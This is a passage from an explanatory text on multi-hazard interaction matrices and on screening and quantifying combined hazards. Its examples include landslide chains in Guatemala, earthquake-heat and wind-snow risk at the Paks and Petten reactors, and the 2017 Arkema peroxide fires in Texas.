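Besides natural hazards, the diagram also includes technological failures, such as a dam collapse, and human activities, such as mining, that can trigger a hazard without anyone intending harm. It leaves out malicious acts. Nine types of arrow show triggering among the three groups, and one of them covers Natech accidents. Gill and Malamud give the example of an earthquake that triggers a reactor meltdown.

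### From pairs to chains

An analyst traces how a disaster might spread by reading the matrix repeatedly, using the column from one step as the row for the next. A storm can cause a flood, and the flood row shows that floods can cause landslides by washing away the foot of a slope. The landslide row leads back to floods, because landslides can dam rivers. The chain is now a loop, and each flood could cause more landslides.

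The magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Nepal in 2015 set off such a chain. It triggered thousands of landslides across 30,000 km², and at least 69 of them dammed rivers. The 1976 earthquake in Guatemala triggered more than 10,000 landslides and other falls of rock and debris, many of them where builders had cut roads and railways badly into the slopes. This is an example of catalysis, which would not appear in the earthquake row alone. Some of the landslide dams later burst and caused more floods.

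But a chain of shaded cells doesn't show that the whole chain is likely, or even possible. The landslide that a flood causes may be too small to dam a river. Suppose that a storm has a 30% chance of causing a landslide in a certain valley, that one landslide in twenty blocks the river, and that half of the blockages flood a village. The chance of the whole chain is

0.3 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0075,

or less than 1%, though every cell along the way is shaded. Where analysts have enough data, they can attach probabilities like these to the branches of a tree. The matrix tells them which branches to draw.

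### Where the evidence comes from

A global matrix shows what could happen somewhere in the world, so it is of limited use to an official responsible for one country. *Construction of regional multi-hazard interaction frameworks, with an application to Guatemala* (Gill, Malamud and colleagues, 2020) presents a matrix for Guatemala and records the source of each piece of evidence.

The researchers began with 169 publications and reports, a little over half of them peer-reviewed. The national civil-protection agency, CONRED, also supplied 267 readable bulletins from 2010, about two-thirds of those it had probably issued over 127 days. The researchers searched the bulletins for six Spanish verbs that might connect one hazard to another, and read the sentences around each match. The verb for "trigger" never appeared. "Generate", "produce", "provoke" and "cause" gave 143 matches, of which 39 described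 an interaction between natural hazards.

Gill also spent nine weeks in the country, visiting volcanoes and a lake where landslides had set off waves. The team interviewed 21 scientists and civil-protection officials and held a three-hour workshop with 16 CONRED staff.

Of the 21 hazards, 19 could affect Guatemala (all but snowstorms and snow avalanches). The finished matrix contains 50 interactions. The literature supported 32 of them, the interviews 28 and the bulletins 9, so a literature review alone would have missed more than a third.

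The workshop is the most interesting part of the study, because it shows how much depends on whom the analyst asks. Each participant drew lines between hazards that could trigger one another in Guatemala. One person drew 8 lines and another drew 35. All 16 agreed on only two interactions. This is how their answers compare with the 50 interactions in the finished matrix:

| Drawn by at least | Interactions drawn | Also in the matrix | Not in the matrix | In the matrix but not drawn |
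|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 participant | 86 | 25 | 61 | 25 |
| 3 participants | 32 | 22 | 10 | 28 |
| 5 participants | 19 | 16 | 3 | 34 |

If every line counts, the participants and the matrix agree on 355 of the 441 cells, or 80%. But 330 of those are cells that both left empty, and two people who each filled in very little would agree about as well. Gill and colleagues therefore use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. Let *a* be the number of cells that both filled (25), *b* the number that neither filled (330), *c* the number that only the participants filled (61) and *d* the number filled only in the matrix (25). The coefficient is

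(*ab* − *cd*) / √((*a* + *c*)(*a* + *d*)(*b* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)) = 6,725 / 24,431 ≈ 0.28.

It rises to 0.51 if an interaction has to appear on at least three diagrams. This rule removes 51 of the 61 lines that do not match the matrix and only three that do. Raising the threshold to five brings no further improvement because it removes more matching lines.

Half of the interactions in the matrix were missing from all 16 professionals' diagrams. This may overstate the gaps in their knowledge. They were asked to draw triggering relationships, but five of the 50 interactions involve only increased probability. Others are very rare, such as an impact from space that causes a tsunami. The matrix is also not an independent check on their answers, because the workshop was one of its sources. Participants could see their neighbours' diagrams, so they may have influenced one another's answers.

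Still, some of the gaps were real. When Gill took a draft back to Guatemala in 2018, some officials doubted that landslides could cause tsunamis there. But during Hurricane Stan in 2005, a debris flow had run into Lake Atitlán and caused a wave that flooded the shore. After discussing the evidence, participants said they had changed their minds.

The level of detail also affects which interactions a matrix can show. For the southern highlands, Gill and colleagues split the broad hazards into 33 narrower ones, such as ash fall and lava flow instead of "volcanic eruption", and filled 114 of 1,089 cells. That is about a tenth, roughly the same share as in the national matrix. But the finer matrix can show that ash makes mudflows more likely, while the national one has a single row for all volcanic activity.

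### Hazards with a shared cause

Nuclear engineers work from a longer list. The ASAMPSA_E project, which involved 31 organisations, listed 73 natural hazards, including biological infestation, and 24 external man-made ones, such as pipeline accidents. Decker and colleagues regard the list as comprehensive because it includes every type of hazard in earlier documents from the IAEA, the association of western European nuclear regulators and others. A more thorough check would be difficult, but a hazard that nobody had listed before could still be missing.

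Experts then identified 577 links between the hazards on the list. Some are cause and effect, as when a storm surge erodes the coast or high wind is a precondition for a storm surge. Others connect hazards that tend to occur together because they share a root cause. A cold front, for example, can bring high wind, lightning, heavy rain and hail within a few hours. The hail does not cause the lightning, so an analyst who recorded only causes and effects would leave the cell for that pair empty and might treat the two as independent.

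Gill and Malamud partly avoid this problem by giving storms their own row in the matrix, with lightning and tornadoes among the effects. This works only if the shared cause is on the list of hazards, and Decker and colleagues point out that a root cause need not be a hazard.

They also record 82 pairs as mutually exclusive, meaning the two hazards cannot occur together, such as extremely high air temperature and ice on the water. Whether a pair is mutually exclusive depends on the length of the period considered, since a hot summer and a frozen river can fall in the same year.

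The reported total of 5,151 possible pairs doesn't match the count of 97 hazards, which make only 97 × 96 / 2 = 4,656 pairs. The higher figure is right for 102 hazards, so perhaps the chart splits a few of the entries.

### How a matrix can mislead

A filled cell shows that two hazards interact, but not how strongly unless the analyst adds that information. A storm triggering a landslide and a landslide triggering a volcanic eruption both get a shaded triangle, though the first is common and the second is barely known. Gill and Malamud's nine-point scale helps, but the Guatemalan interviewees wanted to know how likely and how large each interaction would be in their own country. Gill and colleagues suggest asking experts to estimate this once the matrix is complete.

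An empty cell is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the interaction is physically impossible, that someone looked for it and found nothing, or that nobody looked. CONRED's bulletins, for example, were unlikely to mention a small landslide in a remote valley. Gill and colleagues published a companion matrix that shows how many of their five kinds of evidence support each interaction, so a reader can at least tell which filled cells rest on only one kind. Marking the empty cells in a similar way would help. The nuclear chart does this to a limited extent, since its 82 excluded pairs are combinations that someone considered and ruled out.

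Matrices also go out of date, because a new road or a changing climate can make landslides more likely. Gill and colleagues recommend regular reviews, and other researchers have adapted the 2014 matrix for Istanbul, Nairobi and Kathmandu, according to the catalogue entry *Hazard Interrelationship Matrix (Global Overview)*.

A hazard matrix also leaves out the people and equipment that hazards strike. Gill and Malamud give the example of an earthquake that fills the hospitals shortly before a typhoon. The earthquake doesn't cause or strengthen the typhoon, so the matrix shows no interaction between them, but more people may die because the hospitals are full. The flooded switchgear at Fukushima Daiichi would not have appeared in a matrix of natural hazards either. To capture such effects, an analyst has to add the safeguards as columns or study them separately.

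The most serious limit is that a matrix deals with only two hazards at a time. On 27 May 2010 the volcano Pacaya erupted and dropped ash on much of Guatemala City, 30 km away. Two days later Tropical Storm Agatha arrived. The ash had blocked the city's already inadequate drains, which made the flooding worse. Ash and rain together also caused mudflows and brought down buildings.

An analyst could correctly record that storms trigger floods and that ash makes floods more likely, but neither entry would show that the ash matters mainly when a storm follows it. Similarly, mudflows on the volcano Santiaguito need both loose ash and heavy rain. The matrix for the southern highlands lists ash and rain in separate rows, so someone who looked up only one would not learn that the other was necessary.

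One remedy is to give the combination its own row. Taekema and Brinkman (2019) point out in *Assessing Combinations of Hazards in a Probabilistic Safety Analysis* that a combination of hazards can count as a new single hazard, which analysts can in principle treat like any other. "Heavy rain on fresh ash" would become a row, with mudflows, floods and collapsing roofs among its effects.

This works for a few combinations that someone already has reason to fear, but there are too many combinations for it to work for all of them. A list of 21 hazards has 1,330 possible groups of three, and the nuclear list of 97 has 147,440.

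## Choosing which combinations to analyse

Working out what one hazard would do to a reactor takes too much effort to repeat for 4,656 pairs of hazards, let alone 147,440 groups of three. Analysts therefore start by screening, which means using stated criteria to remove hazards or combinations before the detailed work begins. They might drop a hazard because it cannot reach the site, is extremely rare, or builds up slowly enough for staff to deal with it, or because the plant can withstand it.

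These are sensible reasons to ignore a hazard that occurs alone. But a plant that can withstand a hazard in normal conditions may not withstand it while another hazard is straining the same structure or has disabled a safety system. If the analyst has already excluded one of the two hazards, the analysis will miss the dangerous combination.

### Hazards that have to come back

Engineers call a hazard "within design base" if the plant can handle the strongest version of it that the site could experience. Taekema and Brinkman give the example of a container falling on a structure. If the structure can take the impact, the analyst excludes the hazard. But in an extreme wind, the structure is already under load. Suppose it can bear 100 units of force, the worst container drop applies 80, and the worst wind applies 40. Each hazard is within design base, but together they apply 120.

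Taekema and Brinkman put such hazards back on the list before forming combinations, unless the load they place on the plant is zero. They also bring back any hazard that an analyst dropped after estimating that it would very rarely damage the reactor core, since that estimate may depend on a safety system that a second hazard could disable.

One argument is that a hazard can be left off the list if it is rare enough, since two hazards cannot occur together more often than the rarer one occurs. The logic is sound, but hazards vary in strength. An earthquake that could wreck a plant may be rare enough to drop, while a moderate one that damages only the air conditioning is much more common. The rule is safe only if the analyst has counted every strength that could matter in a combination.

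Hazards that give plenty of warning need similar care. *Guidance for external events analysis*, a manual for Nordic plants published by Sweden's radiation safety authority, lets analysts drop a hazard that builds up slowly enough for staff to take planned precautions. Snow on a roof might qualify, but the staff who would clear it may be busy with another hazard or unable to work outside in a high wind. Taekema and Brinkman do not include this possibility among their reasons for bringing a hazard back into the analysis.

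The safest order is to pair the hazards first and screen afterwards. The Nordic manual recommends forming combinations before removing any hazards from the list. Röwekamp, Sperbeck and Türschmann (2017), in *Development of a library based tool for screening external hazards*, screened first because their list had more than 100 hazards and a complete matrix would have taken too long. At a riverside site in Germany, they began with 17 flood and water hazards. They removed ten because of the site's location and six more on numerical grounds, which left only sudden flooding from heavy local rain. They then considered only combinations that included it. This order would miss two water hazards that were each tolerable alone but dangerous together.

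Some hazards never reach the list. The Nordic manual excludes war, sabotage and terrorism. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), a survey of practice in several countries, risk assessments for nuclear plants typically leave out armed conflict and pandemics, although history suggests that such events recur every few decades or centuries. The agency suggests that analysts could therefore leave out much rarer events too, to avoid biasing their results. One could equally conclude that conflict belongs on the list, because even a war that did not damage a plant could make a long loss of grid power more likely and keep repair crews away.

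### The three criteria used at Petten

Taekema and Brinkman developed their method for the High Flux Reactor at Petten, a research reactor in the Netherlands. They adapted three criteria from the Nordic manual, and a combination can go if it meets any one of them:

1. The analysis of another event already covers the combination.
2. The combination does no more harm to the plant's main safety systems than one of its hazards would do alone.
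3. The combination is rarer than a chosen cut-off.

The first criterion applies, for example, to a burst high-pressure pipe, because analysts who study the burst already consider that it can fill a room with steam, throw debris and make the pipe whip about. The second applies, for example, when one of the hazards would certainly damage the core by itself, because adding another cannot make the outcome worse.

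For the third, the cut-off at Petten was a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁹ a year, or one accident in a billion years. Core damage frequency is the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor-year. Taekema and Brinkman began by assuming that every combination would damage the core, so they needed to know only how often each would occur.

The calculation depends on how the hazards are linked. Taekema and Brinkman call hazards dependent if one causes the other (a consequential combination) or both share a root cause (a correlated one), and independent if they meet only by chance. For independent hazards A and B, the analyst can drop the combination if

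F(A) × F(B) × T/8760 < cut-off,

where F(A) and F(B) are the yearly frequencies of the two hazards, T is the number of hours the plant needs to recover from A, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The hazards do not have to strike at the same moment. What matters is whether B arrives before the plant has recovered from A.

For dependent hazards, the test is

F(A) × P(B|A) < cut-off,

where P(B|A) is the probability that B occurs, given that A has occurred. This probability has an upper limit. Since the combination cannot be more frequent than B itself,

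P(B|A) ≤ F(B)/F(A).

If A occurs once in 1,000 years and B once in 100,000, B can accompany at most one in a hundred occurrences of A.

When a combination is too frequent to drop, the analyst can stop assuming that it always damages the core and instead multiply its frequency by the estimated probability of core damage. The result is lower and more realistic, and may fall below the cut-off.

### How much depends on independence

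Suppose that A is an earthquake that cuts off the grid and B is a tsunami that floods the generators. Suppose too that each happens once in 10,000 years and that the plant needs a week, or 168 hours, to recover. An analyst who treats them as independent gets

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 168/8760 ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

That is about once in five billion years. It is below the cut-off, so the analyst drops the pair. But if one such earthquake in ten causes such a tsunami, the answer is

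10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ a year,

or once in 100,000 years. This is about 50,000 times as often, and 10,000 times the cut-off.

The 0.1 is invented, but a far lower figure would lead to the same decision. To drop the pair as too rare, the analyst would have to show that fewer than one earthquake in 100,000 causes such a tsunami. No historical record is long enough to show that, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether someone marked the pair as dependent. Taekema and Brinkman usually decide this by judgement or from published lists of linked hazards. They think it is often sufficient to ask whether one hazard could conceivably cause or coincide with the other.

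Helander (2017), in *Identification and Analysis of External Event Combinations for Hanhikivi 1 PRA*, worked through a real pair for a plant then planned on the Finnish coast. Strong winds tear up algae and other sea vegetation, which can block the seawater intake. Gusts above 30 m/s have a 3% chance of occurring in a given year. Helander estimated that half of the strongest winds come when the sea is free of ice and that 60% blow towards the site, and assumed a 50% chance that large amounts of algae would then collect at the intake:

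0.03 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.0045 a year.

Serious algae problems of any kind have a probability of about 0.0105 a year, so the answer is within the upper limit. If Helander had treated wind and algae as independent and allowed a week for recovery, the answer would have been about 6 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 750 times lower.

The choice of combinations also depends on the recovery time. In the earthquake example, even the independent pair would rise above the cut-off if the plant needed more than about five weeks to recover. Taekema and Brinkman started with one week for every hazard and called this conservative, which it probably is for a small fire. But even Units 5 and 6 at Fukushima Daiichi took nine days to reach cold shutdown, and a plant in cold shutdown may still lack many of its safety systems.

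The upper limit on P(B|A) can mislead an analyst too, because it is correct only if F(B) includes the occurrences of B that A causes. Suppose that the tsunami record is short and contains no great earthquake, so the analyst puts F(B) at 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁴. The limit on P(B|A) is then 0.01, although the true value in the example is 0.1. An analyst who trusts the limit will lower a correct estimate of P(B|A) to fit it.

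### Why nothing was left at Petten

Six single hazards remained after the earlier screening at Petten: internal flooding, internal fire, dropped loads, strong wind, high water and aircraft crashes. Taekema and Brinkman added back extreme rain and extreme snow. These eight hazards make 64 combinations if each can follow any other or itself. Taekema and Brinkman judged 18 of the combinations dependent, 38 independent, and eight partly dependent and partly independent.

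The first two criteria removed every dependent combination. Nine independent combinations remained after the first frequency test. Three involved dropping a heavy load, which the plant's risk assessment treated as either damaging the core or doing nothing, so a second hazard could not add anything. For the other six, Taekema and Brinkman used the probability of core damage from a large loss-of-coolant accident, in which a big break drains the reactor's cooling water. They judged that accident worse than any of the six, and using its probability put all six below the cut-off.

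The method therefore removed every combination, including some that may be neither rare nor harmless. Taekema and Brinkman say the dependent combinations were removed because of "rather conservative assumptions" in the study of single hazards. If an analyst assumes that every aircraft crash damages the core, a crash followed by a fire cannot look any worse than a crash alone. The total still includes the risk from that combination, counted under aircraft crashes.

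Such a result is reassuring as long as the pessimistic assumptions stay in place. If later analysis shows that only certain crashes damage the core, the estimated risk from crashes will fall, and a fire after a survivable crash could start to matter. The analyst would then have to screen the combinations again, because updating only the single-hazard figures could leave out risk that the pessimistic assumptions had covered.

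The study's treatment of rain and snow is weaker. The earlier analysis had dropped both as within design base without estimating their frequency, so Taekema and Brinkman could not apply the frequency test to independent combinations that included rain or snow. They removed those combinations under the other two criteria instead.

### Two combinations out of 666 at Paks

Siklossy and colleagues studied the Paks plant in Hungary and considered only hazards that begin outside it. They first removed hazards that cannot occur there and those that occur, at any strength, less than once in ten million years. The remaining hazards formed 666 pairs, the number that 37 hazards make.

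For each pair, the analysts recorded how the two hazards are linked and whether they damage the plant in the same way. If they do, their effects may add up on the same equipment, so the analysts checked whether it could withstand the combined load. If the two hazards cause different kinds of damage, the main concern was whether the combination would disturb the plant's operation at all.

They did not think it reasonable to go through all 666 pairs one by one, so they screened them in groups, such as weather hazards and river hazards, and summarised their conclusions for each group. This saves time but makes it harder for an outsider to find out why a particular pair was excluded. Seven combinations remained for detailed assessment.

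One of these was a set of Natech accidents, in which an earthquake or high wind causes several nearby industrial sites to release dangerous chemicals. Siklossy and colleagues dropped it because of the sites' distance and direction and the different effects their accidents would have.

They also dropped storms, but only after the plant's drains were improved. Wind or lightning can cut off the grid, which makes the diesel generators start. Their cooling water runs into the same drains as the rain, so a storm can load the drains with both at once. Two new pipelines now relieve the most heavily loaded parts of the drainage system, and the system can carry extreme rainfall plus the cooling water from one generator at each unit.

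In the end, two combinations needed a calculation of their own.

#### An earthquake in hot weather

A moderate earthquake could disable the system that cools the plant's rooms, either by breaking it or by cutting its power supply. In a hot spell, safety equipment in those rooms might then overheat. Neither the earthquake nor the heat has to exceed what the plant's designers allowed for, so analysts who apply the "within design base" criterion can overlook cases like this.

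Siklossy and colleagues calculated the risk using fragilities. A component's fragility is the probability that it fails at a given hazard intensity. A fan might have a 5% chance of failing in mild shaking, for example, and a 60% chance in severe shaking. Because shaking and heat damage equipment in different ways, they reused their existing earthquake fragility curves instead of working out new ones for shaking in hot weather.

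They repeated the following steps for each degree from 32 to 47 °C:

1. Take the frequency with which each strength of earthquake coincides with weather that hot, and multiply it by the probability that such an earthquake disables the room cooling.
2. Add up the results and divide by the frequency of the weather. This gives the probability of losing the cooling, given the weather.
3. Multiply by the frequency of that temperature and by the probability of core damage if the cooling is lost.

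Adding the results for all 16 temperatures gives the core damage frequency. A simplified version with invented numbers shows its rough size. Suppose that a very hot week comes once in ten years and a moderate earthquake once in 1,000 years. The chance that the earthquake falls in a particular week is 10⁻³ × 7/365, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. If it then has a 30% chance of disabling the cooling, and the loss of cooling has a 10% chance of damaging the core, the frequency is

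0.1 × 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.3 × 0.1 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸ a year.

This is small, but it is about 60 times the cut-off at Petten, even though the two hazards are independent. Other methods would have discarded the pair at the start. Helander excludes earthquakes from all combinations because they are independent of every other hazard on the list, and the Nordic manual assumes that no independent combination is likely enough to matter. Siklossy and colleagues keep an independent pair if its hazards are frequent or if at least one of them lasts a long time, as a heatwave does.

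Their own result was 1.74 × 10⁻⁷ a year. The weakest input was the probability of core damage after the loss of cooling, which they based on a "rough conservative expert judgement". When they shifted these expert estimates by 1 °C, the result doubled or halved. They therefore advise treating the result as an upper bound.

#### Wind with snow

This combination has a calculated core damage frequency of 2.06 × 10⁻⁸ a year. In the most important accident sequences, wind cuts the plant off from the grid and a snowstorm blocks the diesel generators' air intakes.

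Nobody at Paks had seen snow block a generator's intake, so the analysts used expert judgement to set the probability at 0.1 in a heavy snowfall, assuming that no one cleared the snow. They also ignored the possibility that some intakes would stay clear longer than others. Both main accident sequences require blocked intakes, so the calculated frequency should be roughly proportional to this estimate. If a heavy snowfall were certain to block the intakes, the frequency would be about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

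Wind and snow can also load the same roof. Siklossy and colleagues did not reanalyse the structure of the safety buildings because it would have been too complex and expensive. They relied on earlier analyses, some of which had included combined loads, and on the finding that the parts most vulnerable to wind are not those most vulnerable to snow. This argument is reasonable, but it does not rule out a part that can withstand either load alone but not both together.

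### When a low figure is reassuring

The two combinations add about 2 × 10⁻⁷ a year to the core damage frequency at Paks. Single external hazards other than earthquakes contribute about 2 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times as much. Siklossy and colleagues conclude that the plant has enough protection against combinations.

For these two combinations, the conclusion would hold even if the inputs were substantially wrong. An estimate that could be ten times too low is good enough if it would have to be a hundred times too low to change the decision. If each further degree of error doubled the result again, the experts would have to be wrong by about 7 °C before an earthquake in hot weather mattered as much as the single hazards. Even if the air intakes were certain to be blocked, the result for wind with snow would be about a hundredth of the single-hazard figure.

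The comparison is less reliable. The single-hazard figure leaves out earthquakes, although the larger of the two combinations involves one. It also already includes some combinations. The earlier flood assessment, for instance, covered every combination of river hazards, and the hot-weather assessment included the temperature of the Danube. Counting these as combinations instead would make combinations look more important without any change to the plant. Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith (2026), in *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)*, report that analysts still have no settled way to add the risk from correlated hazards to the risk from the same hazards on their own.

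Siklossy and colleagues did not calculate every pair, and a cut-off does not limit the total from the pairs left out, because it applies to one combination at a time. If all 666 pairs each occurred just under once in ten million years and always damaged the core, their combined frequency would be almost 7 × 10⁻⁵ a year, more than three times the figure for single hazards. This is very unlikely, since many of the pairs are impossible or harmless, but the cut-off alone does not rule it out.

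Cut-offs also vary widely. The national rules in this table come from the Nuclear Energy Agency:

| Where | Cut-off per year | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10⁻⁶ | Core damage, in a conservative analysis |
| Canada | 10⁻⁷ | A large release of radioactive material |
| Paks | 10⁻⁷ | The hazard or combination |
| Hanhikivi 1 | 10⁻⁸, or 10⁻⁹ if core damage is almost certain | The combination |
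| Switzerland | 10⁻⁹ | Core or fuel damage |
| Petten | 10⁻⁹ | Core damage |

An analyst using the American cut-off could drop both combinations that Siklossy and colleagues calculated, while one using Petten's would have to keep both. The agency found that many documents that set cut-offs do not explain the choice. Almost none takes uncertainty into account, and they often do not specify whether the cut-off applies to the mean or the median estimate.

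The mean can be much higher than the median. The agency cites a range of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ a year for a small loss-of-coolant accident, with a 5% chance that the true frequency is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. If the uncertainty follows a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the mean about 3 × 10⁻⁴. With a cut-off of 10⁻⁴, an analyst who used the median would drop the accident, while one who used the mean would keep it.

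A low estimate of how often a combination occurs is most trustworthy when it would stay low under different assumptions, as it does for wind with snow at Paks. It is much less trustworthy when it comes from multiplying two small frequencies, because wrongly assuming that the hazards are independent can make it thousands of times too low. In that case, looking for a link between the hazards is a better use of time than refining either frequency.

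Analysing a combination can also reveal cheap improvements, however often the combination occurs. Siklossy and colleagues described the risk from wind and snow as moderate, but still proposed letting the diesel generators draw air from inside their building when snow blocks the intakes. They also recommended assigning people and equipment in advance to clear the roofs, and writing a procedure for powering the room cooling from the plant's severe-accident generators.

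## Calculating risk when one hazard also damages the safeguards

Any combination of hazards that remains after screening needs a full calculation. At Paks, Siklossy and colleagues could end their calculation at a single outcome, damage to the reactor core. A chemical site may have dozens of tanks with different contents, and one earthquake can break several of them along with the equipment that should contain the spill. The analyst has to work out which tanks fail, what escapes, and which safeguards still work.

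### From an earthquake to a risk of death

Krausmann, Cozzani and colleagues (2011), in *Industrial accidents triggered by natural hazards*, set out a nine-step procedure for this. It comes down to six questions:

1. How often does the hazard reach each intensity at the site?
2. How likely is each tank to fail at that intensity?
3. How much escapes, and how fast?
4. Does the substance burn, explode or drift away as a cloud?
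5. Whom would it harm?
6. What is the total over all intensities and all combinations of damaged tanks?

Analysts usually measure an earthquake's intensity by its peak ground acceleration, the ground's strongest horizontal acceleration, expressed as a fraction of gravity (g). For floods they use the depth and speed of the water, and for lightning the number of flashes per square kilometre per year.

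To answer the second question they need a fragility curve, which gives the probability of failure at every intensity. Modelling the structure of every tank in detail would take too long on a large site, so analysts use simplified curves for broad classes of equipment. Misuri, Ricci and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Safety Barrier Degradation*, use one for large steel tanks that are not anchored to their foundations. It amounts to

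P = Φ(0.51 + 1.34 ln *a*),

where *a* is the peak ground acceleration in g, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Half of such tanks would fail at about 0.68 g.

The next table combines this curve with invented earthquake frequencies:

| Peak ground acceleration | Earthquakes per year | Probability that the tank fails | Tank failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 g | 0.01 | 5% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
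| 0.3 g | 0.004 | 13% | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.5 g | 0.002 | 34% | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 g | 0.0002 | 70% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

The total is about 1.8 × 10⁻³ a year, or one failure every 540 years. More than half of it comes from the two weakest earthquakes, which rarely break a tank but happen more often. An analyst who considered only the 0.5 g earthquake would find only slightly more than a third of the total. Krausmann and colleagues allow analysts to use a limited number of reference events. Misuri and colleagues use only one in their case study, which may therefore leave out a good deal of risk.

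Krausmann and colleagues distinguish three sizes of release: a leak through a 10 mm hole, the loss of the whole contents over more than ten minutes, and the loss of the whole contents in under two minutes. The consequences depend on the substance. Ammonia can drift off as a toxic cloud, while gasoline may burn at once, explode later, or evaporate without catching fire. Analysts draw these possibilities as an event tree, which starts with the release and branches wherever more than one outcome is possible. They then multiply the probabilities along each branch.

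Misuri and colleagues' case study is a site with four gasoline tanks, two pressurised vessels of ammonia and one of propane. An earthquake of 0.5 g strikes once in 500 years and ruptures each gasoline tank with a probability of 0.338. Their published frequencies imply that about 5.7% of ruptures lead to a fire or an explosion, so for each tank the frequency is

0.002 × 0.338 × 0.057 ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

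Models of heat, blast and gas dispersion then give the chance of death at each distance. If these fires and explosions would kill a person at a given spot one time in ten (an invented figure), the tank adds about 4 × 10⁻⁶ a year to the risk there. Analysts add up the risk from every tank and outcome to get the individual risk, the yearly probability that someone who is always at that spot dies. They also calculate the societal risk, which is how often an accident would kill at least a given number of people.

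### Several tanks at once

Since an earthquake can damage several tanks at once, the analyst has to consider every combination of damage. Five tanks, each either damaged or intact, give 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations with at least one damaged tank. If each fails with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others, the chances are:

- no tank fails: 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%
- exactly one fails: 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%
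- two or more fail: about 26%

The analyst cannot simply add up the harm from separate accidents. Someone standing between two burning tanks may receive a fatal dose of heat even if neither fire alone would have killed them, and fire crews have to divide their attention between the two fires.

The number of combinations grows quickly once each unit can have several outcomes. The seven units in Misuri and colleagues' case study can be damaged in 127 combinations. There are almost 130,000 if we count separately each type of fire, explosion and gas cloud they list for an earthquake that damages the safeguards, though many of these are too unlikely to matter. A computer can handle them easily, because the probability of each combination is the product of the probabilities for the individual units.

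That multiplication treats the units as independent once the strength of the earthquake is known. Fixing the strength accounts for the most obvious shared cause, but others may remain. Suppose the ground under all five tanks is equally likely to be firm or soft. On firm ground each tank fails with a probability of 0.05, and on soft ground 0.35. The average is still 0.2, and the chance that two or more fail rises only from 26% to 30%. But the chance that all five fail becomes about eight times as high, because soft ground makes every tank more likely to fail.

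### The organic peroxide fires in Texas

In August 2017, Hurricane Harvey flooded Arkema's plant in Crosby, Texas. Some of the plant's organic peroxides had to stay as cold as −29°C or they could catch fire.

*Extreme Weather, Extreme Consequences*, the investigation report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), lists four layers of protection: duplicate refrigeration systems, emergency generators, liquid nitrogen for backup cooling, and refrigerated trailers with their own fuel. The staff also prepared carefully for the storm by stopping production on 25 August, raising portable equipment off the ground, and obtaining a boat and a forklift that could work in floodwater.

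By the afternoon of 27 August, parts of the site were under 1.2 m of water. The crew who had stayed behind switched off the cold warehouses one by one, before the water reached the electrical equipment, and moved the peroxides to other warehouses or trailers. That night only one of the seven warehouses still had power.

At about 2 a.m. on 28 August, the water reached the main transformers and the whole site lost power. The back-up generators started automatically, as they had at Fukushima Daiichi, but here the rising water forced workers to shut them off for their own safety. The water also disabled the liquid nitrogen system. During the day it got into the electrical parts of the forklifts and the vehicles that towed the trailers. The crew moved the last 2,160 containers by hand through chest-high water.

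They filled nine trailers. Six were on higher ground. The other three, which held more than 4,000 containers, could not be moved, and water was starting to enter their fuel tanks. Emergency services evacuated the crew on 29 August. One of the three trailers burned on 31 August and the other two the next day. The six on higher ground had not caught fire by 3 September, when the authorities burned them deliberately. In all, about 160 tonnes of peroxides burned.

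The flood also made it harder to keep people away from the fumes. Highway 90 ran through the evacuation zone, but officials left its eastbound side open because the hurricane relief effort needed it. Police officers drove through the smoke several times.

The CSB attributes the loss of all four layers to a "common mode of failure". Each layer was a sensible precaution against an ordinary fault in another, such as a broken compressor or a power cut, but water could disable all of them. Plotting a fragility curve for each layer against water depth would have shown that they failed at similar depths. The generators would have added little protection in a flood deep enough to reach the transformers.

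Arkema's claim that the situation was "unforeseeable", reported by Good Morning America, is only partly convincing. A 2007 map put the entire site on a flood plain, and the company's insurer pointed out the risk in 2016, but apart from a former manager, the staff seem not to have known. Long-serving employees could not remember more than about 0.6 m of water, and the team that analysed the warehouses' hazards did not record any risk of flooding. However, the flood was higher than the estimated 500-year level, and the CSB found that industry guidance did not require companies to raise critical equipment high enough to escape a flood like this one. Arkema could have foreseen a flood, but a company that followed the guidance might still have lost its generators.

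### An example with two safeguards

The cost of ignoring such a link is easiest to see with only two safeguards. Suppose that an event which threatens a release happens once in 1,000 years, and that either safeguard can prevent the release. Each fails one time in a hundred in normal conditions. If the event leaves them unharmed and they fail independently, the frequency of a release is

10⁻³ × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ a year,

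or once in ten million years.

Now suppose that the event also damages the safeguards, so that each fails with a probability of 0.3:

10⁻³ × 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

This is 900 times as often. Suppose further that both safeguards need electricity from the same source, and that the event has a 0.2 chance of cutting it off. Without power, both are certain to fail. With power, each still fails with a probability of 0.3:

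10⁻³ × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ a year.

The release now happens about once in 3,700 years, which is 2,700 times as often as in the first calculation.

Testing the safeguards one at a time would not fully reveal the problem. Each now fails in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44% of events. An analyst who knew this figure, but not that the safeguards shared a power supply, would multiply the event's frequency by 0.44 × 0.44 and get 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ a year, about 30% too low. Adding more safeguards to the same supply wouldn't help much. The frequency could not fall below 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, because the event cuts the power that often.

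### Where the values for damaged safeguards come from

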